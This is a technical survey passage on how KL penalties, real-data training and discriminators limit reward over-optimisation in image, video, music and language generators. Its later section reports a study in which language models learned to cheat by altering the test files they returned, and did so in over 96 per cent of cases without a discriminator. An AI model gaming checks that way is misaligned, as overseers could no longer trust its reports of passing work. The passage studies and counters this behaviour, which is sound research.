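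The table gives results for the smaller generator, trained with the reward model VideoAlign and tested on text prompts. VideoAlign averages three scores. The last column is the percentage of comparisons with DDRL that each method won, minus the percentage it lost.

| | Reward | Text alignment | Visual quality | Motion quality | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 1.69 | −0.01 | −0.45 | −22.9 |
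| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 | −10.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 1.67 | −0.02 | −0.43 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 1.76 | 0.24 | −0.19 | |

DanceGRPO reached the highest reward partly by following the prompt less closely, whereas DDRL improved all three scores. Voters preferred DDRL by 3.1 to 22.9 percentage points in all 24 comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two reward models and two kinds of input.

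Half of the voters co-wrote the paper and might have recognised their own method's style. There were about 9,600 votes, or some 400 for each of the 24 comparisons. Chance could explain the smallest margins, but not 24 results in the same direction. The base model lost to DDRL by more than either rival did in the table, which suggests that the shortened rival runs had also improved on the base model. DDRL's advantage over a carefully tuned rival is therefore smaller than the first round implied.

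In a separate test, the team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text, using pictures from the base model instead of real ones to isolate the effect of the change in the KL penalty's direction. Text accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.82 with DDRL and to about 0.85 with both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, but voters preferred DDRL's pictures to Flow-GRPO's by 22.1 points and to DanceGRPO's by 53.0. Pictures from the base model seem to be enough to preserve its style, though they can't correct its faults.

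Ye and colleagues also suggest using a generator's prediction error on real data as a warning sign, which requires no voters. When that error had risen by more than 10 per cent, most of the generator's outputs exploited the reward.

### An older habit in language models

Developers of language models had mixed ordinary training into reinforcement learning long before this, as Lewis and colleagues did with their negotiating agents. InstructGPT's developers added the average log-probability of general text to an objective that already had a KL penalty:

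$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log \pi(x)]$$

Apart from a constant, the last term is $-\gamma$ times the forward divergence, so the objective penalised divergence in both directions. It recovered reading-test performance lost during reward training, and worked better than a larger KL coefficient, which lowered the reward without fully recovering that performance.

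InstructGPT used general web text for a different purpose, to preserve the model's broad abilities. Such text provides little information about what a good answer looks like, and InstructGPT still relied on the KL penalty for that. DDRL trains the model on high-quality examples of the kind of video it should produce. Such examples are easier to get for pictures than for a general assistant, which would need good answers to every kind of request.

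### A reward model trained as a discriminator

Continued training on real pictures leaves the faulty reward in place, but a discriminator can correct it. A few image researchers have used one because the standard measures of realism compare large sets of pictures and can't score an individual picture. *AdaNAT* (2024) and its successor *AdaGen* (2026) train a discriminator alongside the policy, as its reward model, to tell real pictures from generated ones.

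Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, start instead from an existing preference model, PickScore. They noticed that such models often gave good pictures low scores. Their method, Adv-GRPO, compares the average PickScore of high-quality reference images with that of the generator's output. If the generated pictures score higher, they take this as a sign that the generator is exploiting PickScore, and they retrain the last two layers of its image network to rate the references above the generated pictures.

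One can't retrain a fixed rule such as text accuracy this way. For that reward, Adv-GRPO uses a weighted average of accuracy and similarity to a reference image, without a discriminator.

Twelve evaluators made 12,000 comparisons between pictures. Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty had almost the same PickScore after training on it, 22.78 and 22.82, but the evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality 70.0 per cent of the time. With the text reward, both reached an accuracy of 0.91, and Adv-GRPO won 85.3 per cent of comparisons on aesthetics. Training on PickScore still lowered image quality below the base model's, so some bias remained.

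Mao and colleagues then dropped the preference model. They instead scored whole pictures and random patches with a small classifier attached to DINO, a vision network trained without labels. A generator trained only to resemble the reference pictures by this measure won 72.4 per cent of comparisons with the base model on aesthetics. Text accuracy also rose from 0.59 to 0.69, although the reward did not measure it.

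The comparison with a KL penalty is less convincing. Flow-GRPO with a penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and a text accuracy of 0.80. Mao and colleagues call the penalty fragile because a large coefficient blocks learning and a small one lets the model exploit the reward. But Liu and colleagues reached 23.31 and 0.92 on a similar base model by tuning the coefficient and training for longer. Mao and colleagues give no human win rates against the penalised version.

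Their references were also synthetic. Qwen-Image, another generator, produced eight for each prompt, so some of the improvement may come from copying a better model. Copying can't explain all of it, because evaluators preferred the DINO version to ordinary supervised training by more than 70 per cent on both aesthetics and quality. The researchers also used anime and science-fiction pictures as references, and the generator adopted those styles. A discriminator keeps a generator close to whatever examples its developers choose, which may be very different from what the base model produces.

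### Both anchors in a video generator

*SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines continued training on real videos with discriminators. This is meant to fix a fault of ordinary supervised training, which made one generator's videos look sharper but almost stopped them moving. Their motion score on VBench, an automatic benchmark, fell from 0.67 to 0.33.

They trained two discriminators to tell real motion from generated motion. One compares neighbouring frames, and the other tracks points through the whole clip. The reward is the log-odds that the motion is real, clipped to a fixed range. A perfect discriminator's log-odds would equal the log of the density ratio between data and generator, as explained in the discussion of ORGAN. They also tried rewarding the probability itself, as ORGAN did, but it barely varied once the discriminator was confident, and learning stalled.

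If $\ell(v)$ is the squared error in predicting the noise added to a video $v$, the generator's loss is

$$A\,\ell(v_{\text{gen}}) + \ell(v_{\text{real}})$$

Here $A$ is the generated video's reward minus the average reward for generated videos. The second term is ordinary training on a real video.

Tests of the separate parts show that real data alone did not prevent over-optimisation. With a fixed discriminator for neighbouring frames, VBench's motion score rose from the base model's 85.9 to 91.0, but its appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6, and the videos became less like real ones by another measure. We would expect this from the two-picture example, since the forward direction does little to exclude exploits. The team blames a mismatch between the two terms' noise levels, and matching them helped. Updating the discriminator on new outputs helped further, raising appearance from 82.5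 to 83.1. The complete method, with both discriminators, reached 83.6 for appearance and 87.0 for motion.

In the main comparison, SHIFT scored 84.69 overall and Flow-GRPO scored 84.63, against 84.41 for the base model. These gains are very small, and they come from automatic measures. The two methods differed more clearly in training time. SHIFT took 2.5 times as long as supervised training, and Flow-GRPO took 19 times as long.

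### Penalising only suspicious pictures

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to pictures whose reward seems unreliable. It ranks each picture in a batch by the proxy reward and by two other scorers, ImageReward and a model of aesthetic quality. If a picture beats 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of 0.20 and 0.30, or 0.70. The penalty applies to the roughly 10 per cent of pictures with the highest uncertainty. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator from time to time, as Ackermann and colleagues did with language models.

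The table compares the base model, which had no reward training, with models trained on GenEval for 2,000 steps without division by the standard deviation. Diversity is the average distance between pictures for the same prompt, measured in a vision network's representation.

| | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
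| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity reward | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

With the selective penalty, the generator learned as fast as with no penalty and avoided much of the damage, but penalising every picture preserved the HPSv3 score better. Penalising every picture also preserved more variety, until GARDO added a reward for good pictures that differ from the others in their group. According to the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, a penalty on every picture maintains the relative probabilities of equally good pictures. This may explain the difference in variety, since penalising only a few suspicious pictures leaves nothing to maintain those probabilities among the rest.

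GARDO's advantage may be mostly speed, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with an ordinary penalty by training for longer. A looser constraint may also help a generator learn to do things the base model almost never does. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent with a KL penalty on every picture, 28 per cent with no penalty and 1 per cent for the base model.

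All of these scores are automatic. He and colleagues include ImageReward and the aesthetic model among their independent checks, but the method also uses both to choose which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 is the better test. The method can't detect a flaw that the proxy and both of these scorers miss, and it would need a lot of compute for video, where the extra scorers are themselves large models.

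## Live musical accompaniment: a KL penalty and a discriminator used together

A loss of variety is easy to notice when a program accompanies a musician, because the musician hears its outputs one after another for minutes at a time. Wu and colleagues found that a generator trained with reinforcement learning learned to play chords that fitted a melody, but also to repeat a few safe ones, even under a KL penalty. Their method, Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT), keeps the penalty and adds a discriminator. They trained the same generator with and without the discriminator, so readers can see what it adds to the KL penalty.

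Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already combined the two methods in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, where they rewarded small language models with a discriminator's score under a KL penalty. But they tested the models on only a few dozen prompts and did not separate the effects of the penalty and the discriminator.

### Playing chords to a melody not yet heard

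GAPT extends an earlier system called ReaLchords. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, divided time into sixteenth notes. At each step the generator chooses a chord token $y_t$, knowing only the earlier melody $x_{<t}$ and its own earlier chords:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x_{<t}, y_{<t})$$

It does not see $x_t$, the melody note that will sound with its chord, because in a live performance both players act at once.

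A generator trained only by likelihood is bad at live accompaniment. After a wrong chord, it tends to continue its own chord progression regardless of the melody. Its chords contained the melody note for 37.0% of the playing time, compared with 70.9% in real songs. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at recovering from its mistakes.

Wu and colleagues computed the KL penalty against a second model, which receives the whole melody before it generates any chords. They did not use the likelihood-trained generator, the usual reference model, because the reward-trained generator would inherit its faults. The penalty is large when the reward-trained generator plays a chord that clashes with later notes, so it learns to anticipate them.

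This penalty produced most of the improvement. Combined with a few rules, but without any reward for fitting the melody, it raised the harmony score from 0.370 to 0.464. Adding two learned rewards for coherence raised the score only to 0.482. Ten musicians who compared short clips preferred the KL-only version to the likelihood-trained model, and preferred the full system to both.

Chord lengths became less varied at each stage after likelihood training. Their entropy, which is higher when a player mixes short and long chords, was 2.19 in real songs and 2.21 for the likelihood-trained model. It fell to 1.80 with the KL penalty and the rules, and to 1.35 in the full system. The reference model scored 1.90, so most of the final loss of variety was not copied from it. The generator could drop many chord lengths because the usual KL penalty is small for leaving out some of those the reference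 model would use.

The penalty also left the generator able to exploit silence. Without the rules, the KL-only version stayed silent during 33 per cent of the melody, compared with 3 per cent for its reference model. Silence can't clash with the next note, so it was presumably an easy way to limit the divergence when that note was unknown. The researchers also tried using the likelihood models' probabilities as the reward, much as an earlier duet system had done, but every generator they trained that way repeated a single chord.

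### What GAPT rewards and penalises

GAPT trains the generator with PPO to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{coh}} + R_{\text{rules}} + R_{\text{adv}}\big] - 0.001\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\phi) + 0.01\, H(\pi)$$

where $\phi$ is again a model that sees the whole melody and $H$ is the entropy of the generator's choices, summed over the steps.

The coherence reward $R_{\text{coh}}$ is the average score of eight networks. Four of them convert the melody and the chords into two vectors and give a high score when the vectors point in similar directions, as they do for a melody and chords from the same song. The other four estimate the probability that a melody and its chords belong together, and were trained on real pairs and on melodies combined with another song's chords. Half the networks of each kind score only rhythm. All eight stay fixed during reinforcement learning and were not trained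 on the generator's outputs, so the generator could learn to exploit their errors.

The rules subtract points for four faults: too much silence while the melody plays, stopping before the melody does, repeating a chord more than four times in a row, and malformed output. The notation uses one token to start a chord and others to hold it, so output is malformed if it contains a hold token for a chord that was never started.

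The discriminator sees only the chords, not the melody. If $D(y)$ is its estimate that the sequence $y$ is real, the adversarial reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big(1 - D(y)\big)$$

### A bonus that an exploit can forgo

Because $D$ lies between 0 and 1, this reward is never negative. It is 2.30 when the discriminator assigns a 90 per cent probability that a sequence is real, 0.69 at 50 per cent, and zero at 0 per cent. A generator that produces an obvious exploit therefore loses only this bonus, however unrealistic the exploit is. The discriminator's score in ORGAN had the same weakness.

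For a perfect discriminator, substituting the formula for $D^*$ from the discussion of ORGAN gives

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

This encourages variety. A progression that the generator plays nine times less often than real musicians do gets a reward of 2.30, while one it plays nine times more often gets 0.11. But beyond that point the reward hardly changes. A progression played a thousand times more often gets 0.001, only 0.1 less, although a KL penalty measured relative to the data would increase by another 4.7 nats.

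Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work out the average of this reward over the generator's outputs. It is

$$\log 2 - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + p_{\text{data}})$$

and it always lies between 0 and $\log 2$. Against a perfect discriminator, a generator that abandoned the data altogether would therefore lose only 0.69 points on average. Such an anchor can hold only if the other rewards are limited too.

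The three-output example gives an idea of this adversarial reward's strength. If the reward is added to the metric scores used for ORGAN (0.1, 0.2 and 1) and training settles where all three outputs earn the same total, the exploit gets 27 per cent of the probability. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 would instead hold it to 0.24 per cent on the same scores. Adding a KL penalty at GAPT's weight of 0.001 to the adversarial reward lowers the exploit's share by less than one percentage point.

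### Keeping the discriminator useful

If the discriminator gives every generated sequence a near-zero probability of being real, the generator learns little from it. Two sequences with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 differ in reward by only 0.001, which variation in the other rewards easily obscures. Frequent discriminator updates cause another problem, because the reward keeps changing while the generator is learning to maximise it.

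Wu and colleagues deal with both problems by limiting when the discriminator learns. For the first 200 generator updates, the discriminator updates once for every five generator updates. After that, it updates only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three generator updates, exceeds 1.0, which gives the generator time to catch up. Over a full run of 1,000 generator updates, the discriminator updated 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times in the second. The researchers also trained it on softened labels, slightly away from 0 and 1, to reduce overfitting.

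A perfect discriminator would never give an average above 0.69, so the average can pass the threshold of 1.0 only when an outdated discriminator is mistaking generated sequences for real ones. If every sequence received the same estimate, that estimate would have to be above 0.63 for the average to pass 1.0. The schedule therefore isn't designed to reach the theoretical end point of adversarial training, where the discriminator gives every output 0.5, because the discriminator would stay frozen at that point. The high threshold makes the reward easier to learn from but leaves some differences from real music undetected.

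#### Discriminators that judge reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used the opposite remedy when training a discriminator to judge reasoning. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they trained language models on worked solutions to mathematical, medical and scientific questions. A discriminator that separates expert solutions from generated ones may learn only to recognise the experts' style, so the researchers labelled a generated solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's and as bad otherwise. They also added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The reward was the logarithm of the discriminator's odds.

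This matching of answers raised the share of GSM8K school mathematics problems that a model with 3 billion parameters solved from 31 to 56 per cent. Comparing final answers is a simple answer check, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as working without an external verifier.

Their discriminator has a harder task than GAPT's because good and bad examples look alike, and the main danger is that it falls behind the generator. After 250 warm-up steps, they update it three times for every generator update. It trains on examples from the 50 most recent batches rather than only the newest, which makes the reward change less abruptly. They also clip extreme rewards, but this made little difference. Accuracy ranged from 52 to 58 per cent across six clipping settings, with no clear pattern, and was 58 per cent without clipping.

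These measures did not make every version stable. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8 per cent accuracy when the discriminator scored each solution only at the end, compared with 70.1 per cent after ordinary supervised training. When the discriminator scored every token, accuracy was 38.4 per cent. In some runs the learned reward rose while accuracy did not, so the generator was over-optimising the discriminator. With the best scoring frequency, the method beat supervised training in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but the researchers chose that frequency after seeing the results.

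The learned reward was also useful after training. Using it to pick the best of 16 sampled solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the unstable 38.4 per cent model, so a discriminator that trained its generator badly could still rank the generator's attempts.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and Provilkov (2025) give the discriminator one expert answer and one generated answer, and it must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The generator and discriminator both receive a partial reward for ties, which helps keep training stable once the answers become hard to tell apart. A single language model fills both roles, and its discriminator training includes answers from all earlier stages so that it does not forget them. Otherwise, the generator could return to an old exploit that was no longer in the discriminator's training data.

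Damani and colleagues combine several of these ideas for language models. Half of the generated examples they use to train the discriminator are recent, and the other half are sampled at random from all outputs so far. They update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the newest outputs is below 80 per cent, a rule close to GAPT's. They concede that these measures reduced the instability but did not remove it.

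### Harmony and variety

Wu and colleagues measured harmony as in the earlier work and used the Vendi Score to measure diversity. The score compares every pair of chord sequences in a set and estimates how many distinct patterns the set contains, so a set of identical sequences scores 1. They tested each system on melodies from songs they had held back and from Wikifonia, a collection that none of the chord generators had trained on.

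| | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords (reproduction) | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
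| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the variety that reinforcement learning had removed. Without it, reinforcement learning reduced diversity on the test songs from 29.5 to 20.8, even with the KL penalty and an entropy bonus. With it, diversity was 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs. Across three random seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.1, so the effect was larger than the variation between runs. The effect was larger still when the researchers replaced PPO with a version of GRPO.

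More diversity is not always better. On the Wikifonia melodies, the likelihood-only model scored 16.4, about 50% higher than the real songs' 11.0, because it played many chords that had little to do with the melody. GAPT scored 11.3, nearly the same as the real songs. The measure is also limited because it compares sequences using part of one of the networks that supplied the coherence reward, so any variety that this network does not detect would not count.

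The gain in harmony is less certain. Harmony rose from 0.476 to 0.497, which is little more than one standard deviation across GAPT's runs. GAPT's chords also contain more notes, an average of 3.18 compared with 3.00 without the discriminator. Wu and colleagues consider these averages close enough to rule out an unfair advantage, but a chord with 6 per cent more notes is more likely to include the melody note by chance, which could account for the 4 per cent rise in harmony. The safer conclusion is that the discriminator did not reduce harmony.

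Real songs in the test set average 3.28 notes per chord, because they mix three-note chords with richer ones. The generator without a discriminator averaged 3.00, which suggests that it had almost stopped producing anything but three-note chords. The discriminator brought back some of the richer chords, which neither the coherence reward nor the KL penalty had done.

### A partner that adapts, and twelve musicians

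A recorded melody does not react to the chords, so for a more realistic test Wu and colleagues trained a second generator to improvise melodies and had it play with each chord generator. GAPT again did better than the version without the discriminator, with harmony of 0.648 against 0.540 and diversity of 12.9 against 5.7. But the likelihood-only model did best on both measures, at 0.650 and 18.1.

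They suggest that the partner had learned to adapt its melody to the chords. A model that ignores the melody can then do well, and the partner also keeps the music close to the finished songs in the model's training data. This is plausible, and the same problem could arise with other simulated partners. The gains that Facebook's negotiating agents made against a simulated partner disappeared against people, so musical generators also need to be tested with people.

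Twelve experienced musicians played a keyboard with the likelihood-only model, ReaLchords and GAPT, without knowing which was which. With each system, they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key midway, and improvised freely while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated three statements on a five-point scale: the harmony matched their melody, the system adapted quickly to changes, and they felt in control.

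GAPT had the highest average on all three ratings. Its advantage over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control (p < 0.05). The researchers do not report a significant advantage for how well the harmony matched. One musician said of ReaLchords that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". This helps explain the ratings, because players can hardly feel in control of an accompaniment that sounds the same whatever they do.

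In these sessions, harmony was 0.448 for the likelihood-only model, 0.462 for ReaLchords and 0.467 for GAPT. Diversity, in the same order, was 12.5, 9.8 and 11.8. The likelihood-only model no longer had an advantage in harmony, as the explanation about the accommodating partner predicts.

The study does not isolate the discriminator's effect on the musicians' ratings. ReaLchords also lacked GAPT's entropy bonus and had trained on one collection of songs instead of three. No musician played with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator. In the tests with recorded melodies, that version and ReaLchords had nearly the same diversity, so the discriminator is probably the main reason for GAPT's better ratings. But only twelve musicians took part, and Wu and colleagues do not mention correcting their statistical tests for the number of comparisons.

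### Where both anchors failed

The clearest failure came when the researchers removed only the rules. The generator learned to write malformed sequences, for example without the proper pattern of starting and then holding each chord. The output was so degenerate that they did not report its harmony or diversity. The KL penalty and the discriminator were still in place, and both should have penalised these sequences, which would not appear in the dataset or in the output of a model trained on it.

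The weights explain how this could happen. A token with a probability of one in a million under the reference model adds about 14 nats to the divergence, which at a weight of 0.001 subtracts only 0.014 points. The discriminator could lower the reward only by the amount of its bonus. The coherence networks were trained only on well-formed music, so their scores for malformed sequences could easily be high enough to offset both the penalty and the lost bonus.

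Restoring only the penalty for malformed output, a rule that checks the notation directly, brought back valid chords, which two learned anchors had failed to do. Harmony was 0.488 and diversity was 25.1. Hand-written rules did the same for Sequence Tutor's molecules, but in both cases they catch only faults that somebody has listed.

Wu and colleagues also tried doubling the weight of the adversarial reward, but harmony fell from 0.497 to 0.456 and diversity from 26.6 to 26.3. The change pushed the generator towards realistic chords and away from following the melody. The discriminator does not receive the melody as input, so it can give a high score to a convincing accompaniment for a different song. Doubling the weight of the coherence reward made almost no difference, and doubling the weight of the rules lowered harmony to 0.475 and diversity to 25.7. These appear to be single runs, and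 harmony varied by about 0.017 between seeds, so only the drop in harmony from the stronger adversarial reward is clearly larger than that variation.

A discriminator that received the melody as well as the chords gave worse results than one that received only the chords. Harmony was lower, at 0.467, as was diversity, at 23.5, and both were also lower on Wikifonia. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords. Alternatively, its task may have become too easy. Real accompanists knew the whole song, while the generator has to predict the next note, so its chords fit less well even when it plays as well as it can. A discriminator that receives both parts could use this difference to identify nearly every generated sequence, and its reward would then carry little information. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

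### How thoroughly the KL penalty was tested

Wu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is insufficient to prevent reward hacking in their setting, but they show this only for a very light penalty. In their ablations, they vary the weights of the three rewards, the training algorithm and the discriminator's input while keeping the KL weight at 0.001. At that weight, the 0.69-point difference in reward between an undecided discriminator and a certain one offsets the penalty for 690 nats of divergence.

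The original ReaLchords provides some evidence about the effect of a heavier KL penalty. It used a KL weight of 0.5 and multiplied its rewards by 50, so its penalty was about ten times as heavy as GAPT's relative to the rewards, though the two reward scales are not quite comparable. It had no rule against malformed output, and it still produced valid chord sequences when the rules it did have were removed. When Wu and colleagues removed the KL penalty from versions trained on the coherence rewards, training became unstable and malformed sequences appeared. A heavier penalty therefore seems able to prevent the malformed output that GAPT needed a rule to stop.

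The heavier penalty did not preserve variety, however. ReaLchords lost more than a third of the entropy in its chord lengths, and some of that loss occurred before there was any coherence reward to exploit. This supports the conclusion about GAPT better than GAPT's own experiments do. But ReaLchords also kept its penalty coefficient fixed, so no single experiment shows how harmony and variety change as the penalty grows.

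Damani and colleagues varied the KL weight when they compared a KL penalty with a discriminator in language models. In one task, the model has to write a short program that solves an arithmetic puzzle and return both the program and its test file, which lets the model cheat by changing the test. The researchers first trained the model on demonstrations, a tenth of which showed cheating, and then rewarded it for passing whatever test it returned.

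Without a discriminator, models trained with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 cheated more than 96 per cent of the time. With a discriminator and a KL weight of 0.001, the rate was 1 per cent. In the main experiment, which used no KL penalty, training with the discriminator raised the share of puzzles the model really solved from 20 to about 60 per cent. Cheating increased briefly around the thirtieth step and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to associate cheating with the generator.

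Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty fails because it works token by token, whereas a discriminator judges the whole output. But the per-token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole sequence, so this can't be the full explanation. A simpler explanation is that the penalty for cheating is too small. If the reference model cheated a tenth of the time, as the demonstrations did, a generator that always cheated would diverge from it by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At the heaviest weight tested, that subtracts 0.023 points from a reward of 1. The weight would have to be above 0.4 to cancel the reward, and it would then also hold back honest improvement.

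The same figures show why a discriminator can work even when the reference model already has the fault. When nine in ten of the generator's successful outputs cheat and only one in ten demonstrations does, cheating is strong evidence that an output was generated.

In a second task, models wrote short stories and a language model judged whether each was better than a human one. A heavier KL penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human writing but lowered the win rate. Training with the discriminator gave a win rate comparable to that of the KL-penalised runs and kept the mix of tones and styles closer to the human one. The discriminator's input again affected training. Given whole stories, the discriminator relied on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training steadier.

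GAPT adds the discriminator's score to the other rewards, while Damani and colleagues multiply it by the test result, so an output earns $D$ if it passes the test and nothing if it fails. In the puzzle task, adding the scores worked much less well, because a model that cheated still kept the point for passing. Multiplying removes that point once the discriminator detects the cheating. The two versions did about equally well when used to train models to repair faulty programs, where the discriminator favoured small edits like those people make.

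GAPT could in principle multiply its coherence reward by the discriminator's estimate in the same way, though Wu and colleagues tested only adding the two. With multiplication, a malformed sequence would lose nearly all its reward instead of just a bonus, but so would a good accompaniment that the discriminator misclassified as fake.
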